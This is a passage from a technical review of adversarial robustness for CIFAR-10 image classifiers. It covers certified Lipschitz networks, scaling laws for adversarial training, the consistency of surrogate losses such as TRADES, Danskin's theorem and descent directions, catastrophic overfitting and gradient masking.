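The certified record at 8/255 is higher than 35.3%. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), Lipschitz-based methods hold it. These methods limit how fast a network's output can change. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) describes one example, the ℓ∞-distance network, in which a unit with inputs z computes

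$$\|z-w\|_\infty+b$$

If every input to the unit changes by at most ε, its output also changes by at most ε. The same limit holds through all the layers, so each class score changes by at most ε. If the highest score exceeds the second highest by more than 2ε, which is about 0.063 at the standard budget, no allowed perturbation can change the label.

Melis and colleagues tried to bring the strengths of adversarial training into certified networks. They train a network to match the outputs that an adversarially trained network gives on clean images, even when the first network sees attacked versions of those images. They add the IBP loss to keep the network certifiable. In a common test setup, this raised certified accuracy by up to 5.40 points over a method that copies the adversarially trained network's internal features.

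### A scaling law for adversarial training

If more images and larger networks have raised robust accuracy, perhaps more of both would close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from the resources used to train it. Their main formula, slightly rearranged, is

$$L(N,D,F)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E(1+F)^{\eta}$$

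Here L is the TRADES loss on attacked test images, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. F is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much synthetic images differ statistically from real ones. An ideal generator would have an FID of 0.

The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the second is the loss due to limited data. The third is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large network and unlimited images.

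They fitted the formula as follows.

1. They generated seven synthetic datasets with FIDs from 35.54 to 1.65, by varying the generative model and the number of steps it took to produce an image.
2. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million images. With rare exceptions, a network saw each image only once.
3. They measured each network's loss on test images under 40-step PGD.
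4. They fitted A, B, E, α and β to networks trained on the best dataset. Keeping those values fixed, they then fitted ζ and η to networks trained on three other datasets.

The fitted exponents were α = 0.24 for network size and β = 0.23 for data, with coefficients A = 6.69 and B = 9.89. The floor had E = 0.48, and the exponents for image quality were ζ = −0.28 and η = 0.16. The positive η means poorer images raise the floor. The negative ζ makes the data term smaller when the images are poor, so adding more of them helps less. The formula also gave accurate predictions for two datasets left out of the fit. It did not fit the worst dataset well, so another formula was developed that could cover all seven.

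A straight line, fitted to the same kind of measurements, converts the loss into robust accuracy under PGD:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

We can apply both formulas to the 73.71% model, which has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. Its three synthetic sources have an average FID of about 1.75. The formulas give a size term of 0.06, a data term of 0.07 and a floor of 0.56, for a total loss of 0.70 and a predicted accuracy of 73.5%. About 80% of the predicted loss comes from the floor. The agreement is close but not exact, because PGD accuracy is usually about one point higher than AutoAttack accuracy. The training data also included one real image for every seven synthetic ones.

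### Compute-optimal models

The same formula shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and data. The number of operations in training is about

$$C\approx 7822\,ND$$

For language models without adversarial training, the usual factor is 6 instead of 7822. The factor is larger here partly because adversarial training searches for perturbations, and also because a WideResNet uses each parameter at many positions in an image.

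For a fixed C, the loss is lowest when

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^\alpha}=\frac{\beta B(1+F)^\zeta}{D^\beta}$$

Since α and β are almost equal, the size and data terms should be about equal. The best network size grows with computation C as C^0.48, and the best number of images as C^0.52. With ten times the computation, both should grow roughly threefold.

By this standard, Wang and colleagues' network was too large for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a smaller network, with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, on more images. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about a point higher, and 93.11% standard accuracy. Another of their models, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7% robust accuracy. They increased the computation to more than 10²¹ operations for the model that reached 73.71%.

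Network size does not have to be exactly compute-optimal. Halving the size of a compute-optimal network and training it for longer increases training compute by only about 10%, and the smaller network takes less compute to run.

### The predicted plateau and the 10³⁰ estimate

With an infinite network and unlimited images, only the floor remains. At an FID of 0, the floor is 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of 89.8%, hence the predicted plateau near 90%. With images of the quality used for the 73.71% model, the plateau is only about 83.5%, so approaching 90% would require better generators.

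Progress towards the plateau is slow. If network size and data grow in the best ratio, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.117), where C is the amount of computation, so halving it takes about 370 times as much.

Bartoldson and colleagues put human accuracy on attacked images at 90.46%, based on a small study. They estimate that matching it would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. That is about 700 million times the computation used for the 73.71% model, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips available at the time.

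The estimate is very sensitive to the fitted constants. With the rounded values above, the formula gives 88.7% at 10³⁰ operations and never reaches 90.46%. Near the plateau, raising the target by one point can change the required computation from very large to infinite. The estimate is more useful as evidence that scaling this training recipe is impractical than as a forecast of the computation needed for human-level robustness.

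### Other scaling studies

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, also found slow progress. They trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, varying the size, loss, activation function, training length and number of attack steps. Some were also trained on one million synthetic images. The highest AutoAttack accuracy at each level of computation C grew in proportion to C^0.01. At that rate, ten times the computation would raise an accuracy of 60% to only about 61.4%.

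This law is hard to extrapolate because its exponent has only one significant digit. Raising robust accuracy from 60% to 70% would take about five million times the computation if the exponent is 0.010, but only about 60,000 times if it is 0.014. The law also has no plateau, so it would eventually predict accuracies above 100%. It leaves out image quality, which explained much of Wang and colleagues' improvement.

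Debenedetti and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict robust accuracy from the training choices. The most useful predictors were whether the network was trained on synthetic images, which loss it used and how many parameters it had. Without synthetic images, robust accuracy varied widely with the loss and with whether training averaged the network's weights over time. With synthetic images, these choices mattered less and network size mattered more.

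Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, studied a different problem, testing 36 existing models on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The attacks included colour changes, geometric masks and image corruptions, with no limit on the size of the perturbation. The models had trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, and most had no adversarial training.

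In that study, a tenfold increase in training data was associated with a 3.2-point reduction in the share of successful attacks, and a tenfold increase in model size with a 13.4-point reduction. But the larger models had usually trained on more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of data fell to 0.5 points, while the effect of size was still 12.5 points. Bartoldson and colleagues could separate the two effects more reliably because they trained each network size on several amounts of data. They found that size and data mattered about equally, but they studied adversarial training and a different kind of attack, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

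### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The CIFAR-10 scaling law has worked well for moderate extrapolations. The largest network in the fit used about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, and the model that reached 73.71% robust accuracy used about six times as many. The law also correctly predicted that a smaller network with more data would beat Wang and colleagues' model.

With much more computation, the predictions depend on the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues compared three formulas at 10²⁵ operations, about 7,000 times the computation of their best model, with images of current quality. Their main formula gives a loss of 0.61, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of 80%. The formula that covers all seven datasets gives 0.63, or 79%. A simple power law without a minimum loss gives 0.50, or 88%.

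The height of the plateau is also uncertain. The formula for all seven datasets has a loss floor of 0.52 at an FID of 0, which lowers the plateau from 89.8% to 86.8%. Both figures rely on a straight line that converts loss into accuracy. That line cannot hold everywhere, because it gives 126% accuracy at zero loss, and the runs used to fit it all had losses well above the predicted floor.

The laws also describe only WideResNets trained in one way, and other methods may have a different plateau. For a WideResNet with 302 million parameters, trained on 500 million images of the quality that Wu and colleagues used, the main formula predicts a robust accuracy of 73.1%. Wu and colleagues' transformer, which has the same number of parameters, reached about 75%, even though its training repeated the same 50 million synthetic images several times.

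## Whether minimising the training loss minimises robust error

Adversarial training minimises a worst-case loss, usually cross-entropy, whereas robust error is the rate of mistakes under attack. This mismatch did not raise robust error for two Gaussian classes, but it did in Li and Telgarsky's two-point example. A loss is adversarially consistent for a distribution if every sequence of models that drives the expected worst-case loss to its minimum also drives robust error to its minimum. Without this property, even perfect training on unlimited data could produce a model whose robust error is above the minimum.

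### Surrogate losses without an attacker

Suppose there are two classes, and a model gives each input a score f(x) and predicts its sign. The usual losses have the form φ(y·f(x)). The logistic loss is φ(α) = log(1 + e^(−α)), and the hinge loss is φ(α) = max(1 − α, 0). At an input whose label is +1 with probability η, a score of α has the average loss

$$C(\eta,\alpha)=\eta\,\phi(\alpha)+(1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha)$$

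Without an attacker, the best model minimises this quantity separately at each input. With the logistic loss and η = 0.7, the best score is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This is positive, so the model predicts the more probable label. Frank builds on a 2006 theorem by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, which shows that a convex loss is consistent for every distribution exactly when it is differentiable at zero and slopes downwards there. The logistic and hinge losses both meet this condition.

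### How an attacker breaks consistency

This guarantee fails under attack. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues proved in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) that no convex loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution. Frank and Niles-Weed give a short proof in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023).

1. Let both classes be equally common and uniformly distributed over the same ball of radius R. Let the budget be 2R, so the attacker can move any input to any other.
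2. The input contains no information about the label, so every classifier has an error of at least ½. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of exactly ½.
3. If φ is convex, the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is at least φ(0). The lowest possible adversarial risk is therefore φ(0), and a model that scores every input zero reaches it.
4. Now let the score be 1/n at the centre of the ball and −1/n everywhere else. The attacker can always reach a score with the wrong sign, so the loss on every example is φ(−1/n). This approaches φ(0) as n grows, but the robust error is 1 for every n.

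With the hinge loss and n = 1,000, the adversarial risk is 1.001, just above the minimum of 1, yet the model gets every attacked example wrong.

The problem also occurs with ordinary distributions and with scores less artificial than one with a spike at a single point. In the earlier example, the two classes have normal distributions with means −1 and +1. With a budget of 2, the attacker can shift both classes onto the same distribution, so no model has an adversarial risk below φ(0). If the score alternates between 1/n and −1/n on intervals of length 1, the attacker can give any input a score of either sign. The robust error is therefore 100%, even though the risk again approaches the minimum as n grows.

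Without consistency, minimising the training loss is not guaranteed to minimise robust error, but it still can. Consistency requires robust error to approach its minimum along every sequence of classifiers that minimises the training loss, and gradient descent may never produce the sequences that violate this. As in the two-point example, raising the decision threshold slightly above 1/n restores the best robust error.

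### Losses that are consistent for every distribution

Frank and Niles-Weed found exactly which losses avoid the problem. They assume that φ is continuous, non-negative and non-increasing, and that it approaches zero for large margins. Such a loss is adversarially consistent for every two-class distribution if and only if

$$\inf_\alpha\ \tfrac12\phi(\alpha)+\tfrac12\phi(-\alpha)\;<\;\phi(0)$$

The left side is the lowest average loss at an input whose two labels are equally likely. The condition requires some nonzero score to have a lower average loss there than a score of zero.

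| Loss | φ(α) | φ(0) | Lowest loss for a coin toss | Consistent for every distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(1 − α, 0) | 1 | 1 | No |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−α)) | 0.69 | 0.69 | No |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^α) | 0.50 | 0.50 | No |
| Sigmoid shifted by 1 | 1/(1 + e^(α−1)) | 0.73 | 0.50 | Yes |
| ρ-margin | 1 for α ≤ 0, falling in a straight line to 0 at α = ρ | 1 | 0.50 | Yes |

The proof uses the attacker's best attack, which turns the two classes into a fixed pair of perturbed distributions. As the adversarial risk approaches its minimum, the model must become nearly optimal on the perturbed data, and the attack must nearly maximise the model's loss. To conclude that the attack also nearly maximises the number of mistakes, we have to rule out scores close to zero, where a tiny change in score flips the label. The condition rules them out by ensuring that such scores incur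 a high loss at every input.

For the ρ-margin loss, the excess robust error is at most the excess adversarial risk, because the loss is never smaller than the count of mistakes and the two have the same minimum value. However, the loss is flat for negative margins, so its gradient is zero on every example the model gets wrong. Convex losses are not flat on mistakes, which helps explain why people train with them.

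These results allow the model to be any function, and the guarantees are weaker for limited families of models. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) showed that for linear models, no convex loss satisfies even calibration, a pointwise condition related to consistency. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) extended this to one-layer neural networks. It also showed that calibration does not guarantee consistency under attack, and that positive results for such families need assumptions about the data.

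### When a convex loss is consistent anyway

A convex loss can still be consistent for a particular distribution. Frank proved that if the inputs have a probability density, losses such as the logistic and hinge losses are adversarially consistent exactly when the robust Bayes classifier is unique. Here, two robust Bayes classifiers count as the same if any relabelling of the inputs on which they disagree still gives a robust Bayes classifier.

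For the normal distributions with equal variances discussed earlier, a convex loss is therefore consistent only at budgets below half the distance between the means. Two normal distributions with the same mean and different variances meet the uniqueness condition at every budget. Frank also describes a distribution that has a unique best classifier without an attacker but fails the condition at every positive budget.

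*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives an equivalent condition that is easier to interpret. The robust Bayes classifier is unique if and only if, after some optimal attack, a zero share of the data lies at inputs where both labels are equally likely. Convex losses therefore fail only when every optimal attack leaves a positive share of the data at such inputs.

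### From excess risk to excess robust error

Consistency describes what happens in the limit, as the training loss approaches its minimum. In practice, training stops short of that minimum, and Frank's 2025 paper proves three bounds on how much robust error the remaining excess risk allows.

If the robust Bayes error is zero, the robust error is at most the adversarial risk divided by φ(0). For the logistic loss, this bound is 1.44 times the adversarial risk.

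The next bound applies if, after an optimal attack, the less likely label has probability at most q at every input, for some q below ½. The excess robust error is then at most

$$\frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\phi(0)-\inf_\alpha C(q,\alpha)}$$

times the excess adversarial risk. For the logistic loss, this factor is 5.3 when q is 5%, 20 when q is 25% and 130 when q is 40%. An excess risk of 0.01 therefore guarantees an excess robust error below 5.3 percentage points in the first case and guarantees nothing in the last.

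The third bound covers every distribution for which the robust Bayes classifier is unique. It weakens as the two labels become almost equally likely on more of the attacked data. Nobody has shown that any of the three bounds is the best possible.

### What the theorems suggest about CIFAR-10

A simple argument extends part of this to ten classes. If a network mislabels an input, it gives the correct class a probability of at most ½, so the cross-entropy there is at least log 2, or 0.69. Averaging over the test set gives

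$$\text{robust error}\le\frac{\text{adversarial risk}}{\log 2}$$

whatever the distribution. The best leaderboard model has a robust error of 26.29%, so its worst-case cross-entropy on the test images averages at least 0.18.

If the CIFAR-10 classes are more than 2ε apart, the lowest possible adversarial risk is zero. The model's risk would then be well above the minimum, and the cause would be a failure to minimise the loss on new images, not inconsistency. If some images from different classes are closer than 2ε, inconsistency becomes possible, but only if the overlap is balanced enough for the attacker to create images that are exactly equally likely to come from either class.

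Neither case has been verified for photographs. The consistency theorems cover two classes and allow any function as a model, while CIFAR-10 has ten classes and people train networks of limited size. The uniqueness theorem assumes that the data have a probability density, which pixel values do not because they come in 256 steps. Even with a density, there is no general method for checking uniqueness in more than one dimension. Limited label noise does not guarantee uniqueness either, since Frank points to a distribution with such noise whose robust Bayes classifier is not unique.

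### TRADES and the boundary error

TRADES, the loss that raised the leaderboard record in 2019, comes from a different way of bounding robust error. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the identity

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}$$

The natural error is the share of inputs that the model mislabels without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. For two classes, this leads to the bound

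$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)-R^*_{\text{nat}}\ \le\ \psi^{-1}\left(R_\phi(f)-R^*_\phi\right)+\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\left(\frac{f(X)f(X')}{\lambda}\right)\right]$$

Here R\*_nat is the lowest possible natural error, R_φ is the standard risk with the loss φ, and R\*_φ is its minimum. The function ψ⁻¹ converts excess risk into excess error when there is no attacker, and is the identity for the hinge loss. λ can be any positive number, and φ(0) must be at least 1. The derivation takes three steps.

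1. By the ordinary theory of surrogate losses, the natural error exceeds its minimum by at most the ψ⁻¹ term.
2. The boundary error is at most the probability that the score changes sign somewhere within ε of the input.
3. When the sign changes, f(X)f(X′) is negative or zero, so φ is at least 1. The average of the worst φ is therefore at least as large as that probability.

TRADES minimises a simplified version of the right side, the sum of the ordinary loss and the penalty. The penalty does not use the label, so unlabelled images can help estimate it.

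Zhang and colleagues describe the bound as the tightest possible that holds for all distributions and all classifiers. More exactly, they proved that for any value between 0 and 1 there are a distribution, a classifier and a λ for which the left side has that value and the two sides are almost equal. Their example has two inputs, each at least as likely to be labelled +1 as −1, and a classifier that gives both a negative score. Because the score never changes sign, the boundary error is zero, and a small λ brings the penalty close to zero. The example shows that the bound cannot be improved for a classifier whose excess error is all natural, but it doesn't show how closely the penalty follows the boundary error.

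A model that minimises an upper bound on robust error need not minimise robust error itself, even if the bound is tight. This bound also compares robust error with the lowest natural error, which may be unattainable under attack. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, the labels alternate along a line in strips of width ε, so the lowest natural error is zero but even a robust Bayes classifier has a robust error of ½. In training, Zhang and colleagues also omit ψ⁻¹, tune λ as a hyperparameter and replace φ with a multiclass loss.

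They tested the bound on a network that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 3s. With λ = 2, the robust error was 0.57%, and the bound exceeded it by 0.67 percentage points. The bound was therefore more than twice the robust error, although they consider the difference very small.

The two-class version of TRADES avoids the counterexample with two identical classes. With the hinge loss and λ = 1, scoring every input zero gives an ordinary loss of 1 and a penalty of 1. A constant score of 1 gives a total of only 1, so the objective is lower for a model that predicts one class consistently. The multiclass version can fail to avoid the counterexample, because implementations usually measure the change in the network's output by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero whenever the outputs agree, even if they are undecided. Nearly undecided models that change sign within every ball can then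 come arbitrarily close to the minimum again.

On CIFAR-10, the penalty's weight mainly trades standard accuracy for robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues measured this with a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, and 20-step PGD.

| Penalty weight (1/λ) | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

TRADES reached 56.61% accuracy under the same kind of attack with a larger WideResNet-34-10 and a weight of 6, compared with 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues.

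### A different objective for the attacker

With more than two classes, an attacker that maximises the surrogate loss can also miss perturbations that cause errors. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy may leave the predicted label correct while another perturbation makes it wrong.

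| | Correct class | One wrong class | Each of the other eight | Cross-entropy | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation A | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.21 | Correct |
| Perturbation B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.71 | Wrong |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can choose a perturbation that causes no error and miss one that does. For each wrong class, Robey and colleagues instead find the perturbation that maximises that class's score minus the correct class's score, then keep the one with the largest difference. If this difference is positive, the perturbation causes a mistake; otherwise, no perturbation within the budget does. The network then trains to minimise cross-entropy at the chosen perturbation. The game is non-zero-sum because the attacker and the trainer optimise different quantities.

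The guarantee for the attacker assumes an exact search, which is no easier for a deep network than before. CIFAR-10 also needs nine searches per image, one for each incorrect class. With two classes, cross-entropy depends only on the difference between the two scores, so both objectives lead to the same perturbations. In that case the new formulation reduces to ordinary adversarial training, and Frank and Niles-Weed's counterexample still applies.

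Robey and colleagues report that their attack matches AutoAttack on leading CIFAR-10 models. Networks trained against it are about as robust as those from standard adversarial training. They do not show the overfitting that Rice and colleagues found, although stopping training early also prevents it.

The AutoAttack results for Mądry and colleagues' network also suggest that the attacker's objective matters little once a network has been adversarially trained. Their network had almost the same accuracy under the cross-entropy attack as under the attack that targets each wrong class in turn.

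### Guarantees for a limited family of models

Consistency theorems usually compare a model with the best of all possible functions, which a network of fixed size may be unable to represent. H-consistency bounds compare it with the best model in a chosen family H. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, proved the first such bounds for cross-entropy with any number of classes. Without an attacker, and if certain correction terms are zero,

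$$\text{excess error}\le\sqrt{2\times\text{excess cross-entropy}}$$

where both sides measure the excess over the best model in H. A model within 0.02 of the lowest cross-entropy is thus within 20 percentage points of the lowest error. The correction terms, called minimisability gaps, measure how much lower the average loss could be if we could choose a different model from H for each input. They vanish if H contains every function, but usually not for a smaller family.

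Even this guarantee fails for the usual losses under attack. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) shows that the worst-case version of a convex loss has no useful H-consistency bound for most model families in common use. Mao and colleagues therefore designed "smooth adversarial comp-sum losses", which add a smooth term to cross-entropy and related losses, and proved H-consistency bounds for them.

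In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets, the new losses gave higher robust accuracy and substantially higher standard accuracy than Gowal and colleagues' version of TRADES, a strong baseline. Zhong reports that the advantage held in every setting tested, including under AutoAttack, over three training runs each. The TRADES models were therefore not on the Pareto frontier for CIFAR-10. It is unclear from the experiments whether the gain comes from the consistency guarantee or from the smooth term's effect on training.

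### How much of the shortfall the loss can explain

The choice of loss probably explains only a few points of the best model's 26.29% robust error. Rice and colleagues matched TRADES's leaderboard score with the original loss. Among leaderboard models trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, new losses and other changes to training since Gowal and colleagues' 2020 model have together raised robust accuracy by less than one point, far less than extra images have.

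These comparisons cover only losses that people have managed to train with. A loss that is consistent for every distribution and also easy to optimise might do better. However, when Rice and colleagues' network overfitted, the improvement from lowering cross-entropy did not carry over to new images, although it did reduce mistakes on the perturbed training images.

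## Whether training solves the min-max problem

The optimality proofs for linear models start from an exact formula for the worst perturbation, and most of them also assume that training reaches the lowest possible loss. Deep networks have no such formula, and training them may not reach the lowest loss.

### Danskin's theorem

For a single example, the quantity to be lowered is the worst-case loss f(θ), the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed δ. Its gradient is not obvious, because the worst perturbation changes with θ. Danskin's theorem, from 1966, gives the rate at which f changes when the parameters move in a direction d:

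$$D_d f(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)}\ d\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

Here S\*(θ) is the set of perturbations that attain the maximum. If there is only one, f has an ordinary gradient, which equals the gradient of the loss with that perturbation held fixed. The trainer can therefore find the worst perturbation and take a normal gradient step on the perturbed image.

Mądry and colleagues used the theorem to justify this procedure. They also stated a corollary that a step against the gradient at any maximiser, even if it is not the only one, lowers the worst-case loss if the gradient is nonzero.

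The theorem requires a loss that is differentiable in the parameters, which rules out networks with ReLU units, whose output max(0, z) has a kink at zero. It also requires perturbations that exactly maximise the loss. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version for non-smooth losses, but it still requires at least one exact maximiser. If the perturbation is good but not an exact maximiser, the computed gradient can be zero, which stops training. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their networks violate the assumptions, but found that the loss still fell steadily.

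Their experiments suggest that PGD comes close to the maximum loss. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The resulting perturbations were about as far apart as random points within the budget. A typical image therefore has many very different perturbations that are almost equally damaging, which makes it a poor fit for a theorem that works best when there is only one.

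### When a gradient step raises the worst-case loss

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that the corollary is false. When several perturbations tie for the highest loss, a step that lowers the loss at one of them can raise it at another.

A step of adversarial training can raise the worst-case loss, even with one training input. Let the classifier's score be wx + b, the input x = 0 with label +1, and the perturbation budget 2. Training starts at w = b = 0, where every perturbation gives a score of 0 and a logistic loss of 0.69. Suppose the attack returns δ = 2. The gradient with respect to (w, b) is then (−1, −½), and a step with learning rate 0.1 gives w = 0.1 and b = 0.05. The worst perturbation is now δ = −2, which gives a score of −0.15 and a loss of 0.77. A smaller learning rate still raises the worst-case loss,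 because the new worst score is always −1.5 times the learning rate.

PGD would not avoid the problem. When w = 0, the loss does not depend on the input, so the attack stays at its random start. The training step then raises the worst-case loss whenever that start is more than ½ from zero, which happens three times out of four.

A better step exists. Averaging the gradients at δ = 2 and δ = −2 gives (0, −½), which changes only b and lowers the worst-case loss to 0.67. Latorre and colleagues' method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), generalises this. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, it computes a finite set of perturbations and looks for the best weighted combination of their gradients g₁, …, g_M. The best weights are those that make the combined gradient shortest:

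$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i\,g_i\Big\|,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i=1$$

The step against this combination lowers the loss at all M perturbations at once, if any direction does.

On CIFAR-10, DDi raised robust accuracy faster than PGD early in training, but Latorre and colleagues obtained this result with smooth activation functions and without batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales a network's internal values. With ReLU units and batch normalisation, which most CIFAR-10 networks use, ordinary PGD training still did better. Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher, one of the co-authors, remarks in the lecture slides *Mathematics of Data* (2023) that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

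One possible reason is that a method can converge without lowering the loss at every step. If the loss is convex in the parameters, the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) includes this version of Danskin's theorem. A small step against a subgradient may raise the loss, as in the example above, but it brings the parameters closer to every point where the loss is lower.

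The convex case also shows what an imperfect attack costs. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, proved that after H steps of a suitable size, the average of the parameter vectors satisfies

$$\text{excess worst-case loss}\ \le\ \frac{G\,\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|}{\sqrt H}+\text{average shortfall of the attack}$$

where G bounds the length of the gradients, θ₀ is the starting point and θ\* the best solution. The first term vanishes with longer training, but the second does not. If the attack finds perturbations whose loss is on average 0.05 below the true maximum, the guarantee never gets better than 0.05. Deep networks are not convex, so for them this is only a rough guide.

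### Catastrophic overfitting

The shortfall can grow during training because the network adapts to the attack. This is a particular danger with the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is attractive because it takes much less compute than PGD. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) found that one-step training from a random starting perturbation could work nearly as well as PGD training. It also found that robust accuracy could suddenly fall to almost zero during training, a failure it named catastrophic overfitting.

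Cevher reports results for a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM. Its accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 42.64% but ended at 1.49%, and its accuracy under Auto-PGD ended at 0.00%. Yet the final network correctly labelled 94.22% of FGSM-perturbed images, compared with 75.43% of unaltered ones. FGSM raised accuracy because it uses the correct label to compute the perturbation. The perturbation therefore carries information about the label, which the network had learned to use.

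The failure is possible because FGSM tests only perturbations that move every pixel value by the full budget, here 8/255. A network can therefore lower its training loss by making the loss low at that shift, even if it is high at 4/255. PGD with steps of 2/255 passes through the smaller shifts and finds the error. Training has then minimised the loss on FGSM's perturbations, but that loss is no longer close to the worst-case loss.

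### Hidden gradients

Catastrophic overfitting is a form of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients stop pointing towards harmful perturbations that still exist. The gradients may be close to zero, random or misleading. Training against a gradient-based attack can encourage masking because the training loss falls whenever the attack fails, even if the network is no more robust.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and attacks adapted to each defence broke six of these completely and one partially. Four of the seven were CIFAR-10 defences with a budget of 0.031, about 8/255, and their accuracy fell to between 0% and 9%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept an accuracy of 47%.

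Croce and Hein found that very large output scores can also mask gradients. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* describes the same effect in text classifiers, where an attacker can undo the apparent robustness by rescaling the scores.

These results support training with a multi-step attack, but they don't show that multi-step attacks are exact. Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, changed the attacker's loss to obtain a guarantee for the inner search. Their attacker maximises −φ(−α) instead of the usual loss φ(α), where α is the margin. For the logistic loss, this is −log(1 + e^α), which is steep when the network is confidently correct, whereas the usual loss is flat there. They proved that PGD on this loss converges for two-layer networks.

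### An attacker that moves the whole dataset

PGD attacks each image separately. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues asked whether the attacks on different images could help one another. Their attacker has no fixed budget but pays a penalty for distance, so for a training example ẑ it looks for

$$\max_z\ L(\theta,z)-\lambda\|z-\hat z\|_2^2$$

If λ is large enough, the inner maximization is concave and gradient ascent solves it. But the perturbations are then so small that adversarial training is almost the same as ordinary training. At useful values of λ, the inner maximization has many local maxima.

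The exact solution has a property that can be checked without knowing it. Suppose the attacker moves example 1 to point A and example 2 to point B. If swapping the two destinations would shorten the total squared distance, the attack was not optimal, because the swap leaves the total loss unchanged and reduces the penalty. An attack for which no such rearrangement helps, among any number of examples, is cyclically monotone. (For labelled images, a swap makes sense only within a class.)

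In one two-dimensional example, gradient ascent run separately on each point moves (−1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98) and (1, −1) to (−3.96, −2.00). The squared distances sum to 36.6, but swapping the destinations reduces the sum to 28.0. With λ = 3, the original attack's penalty is about 26 units higher than it would be with the destinations swapped.

They proposed two remedies. The first, multi-start particle ascent, tests each example in a batch at the endpoints found for the others, then continues the ascent from the best one. They proved that, if the data have a density that is positive everywhere, this method comes arbitrarily close to the true maximum with a probability that approaches one as the batch grows. The second remedy replaces the separate searches with one neural network that maps every image to its perturbed version. The map is the gradient of a convex function, which guarantees cyclical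 monotonicity.

The CIFAR-10 results are for ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, so they are not comparable with results for ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Standard accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.12% | 14.76% | 0.20% | not given |
| Standard adversarial training | 90.05% | 53.37% | 50.26% | 659 s |
| Attack by an unrestricted neural network | 89.46% | 50.34% | 44.27% | 11,051 s |
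| Multi-start particle ascent | 91.39% | 55.31% | 54.47% | 3,612 s |
| Attack by the gradient of a convex network | 91.41% | 58.11% | 57.71% | 4,037 s |

The best method beats standard adversarial training by 7.45 points under AutoAttack but takes about six times as long to train. Its accuracy is nearly the same under PGD and AutoAttack. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues take this as proof that the gain is not due to gradient masking, but it only rules out masking that weakens PGD without also weakening AutoAttack.

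The size of the gain warrants caution for two reasons. The baseline is weak, since RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 69.24% at this ℓ2 budget for a network that Engstrom and colleagues trained in 2019 with plain adversarial training. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also did not aim for a state-of-the-art training setup, and it is unknown whether their methods would improve a stronger one.

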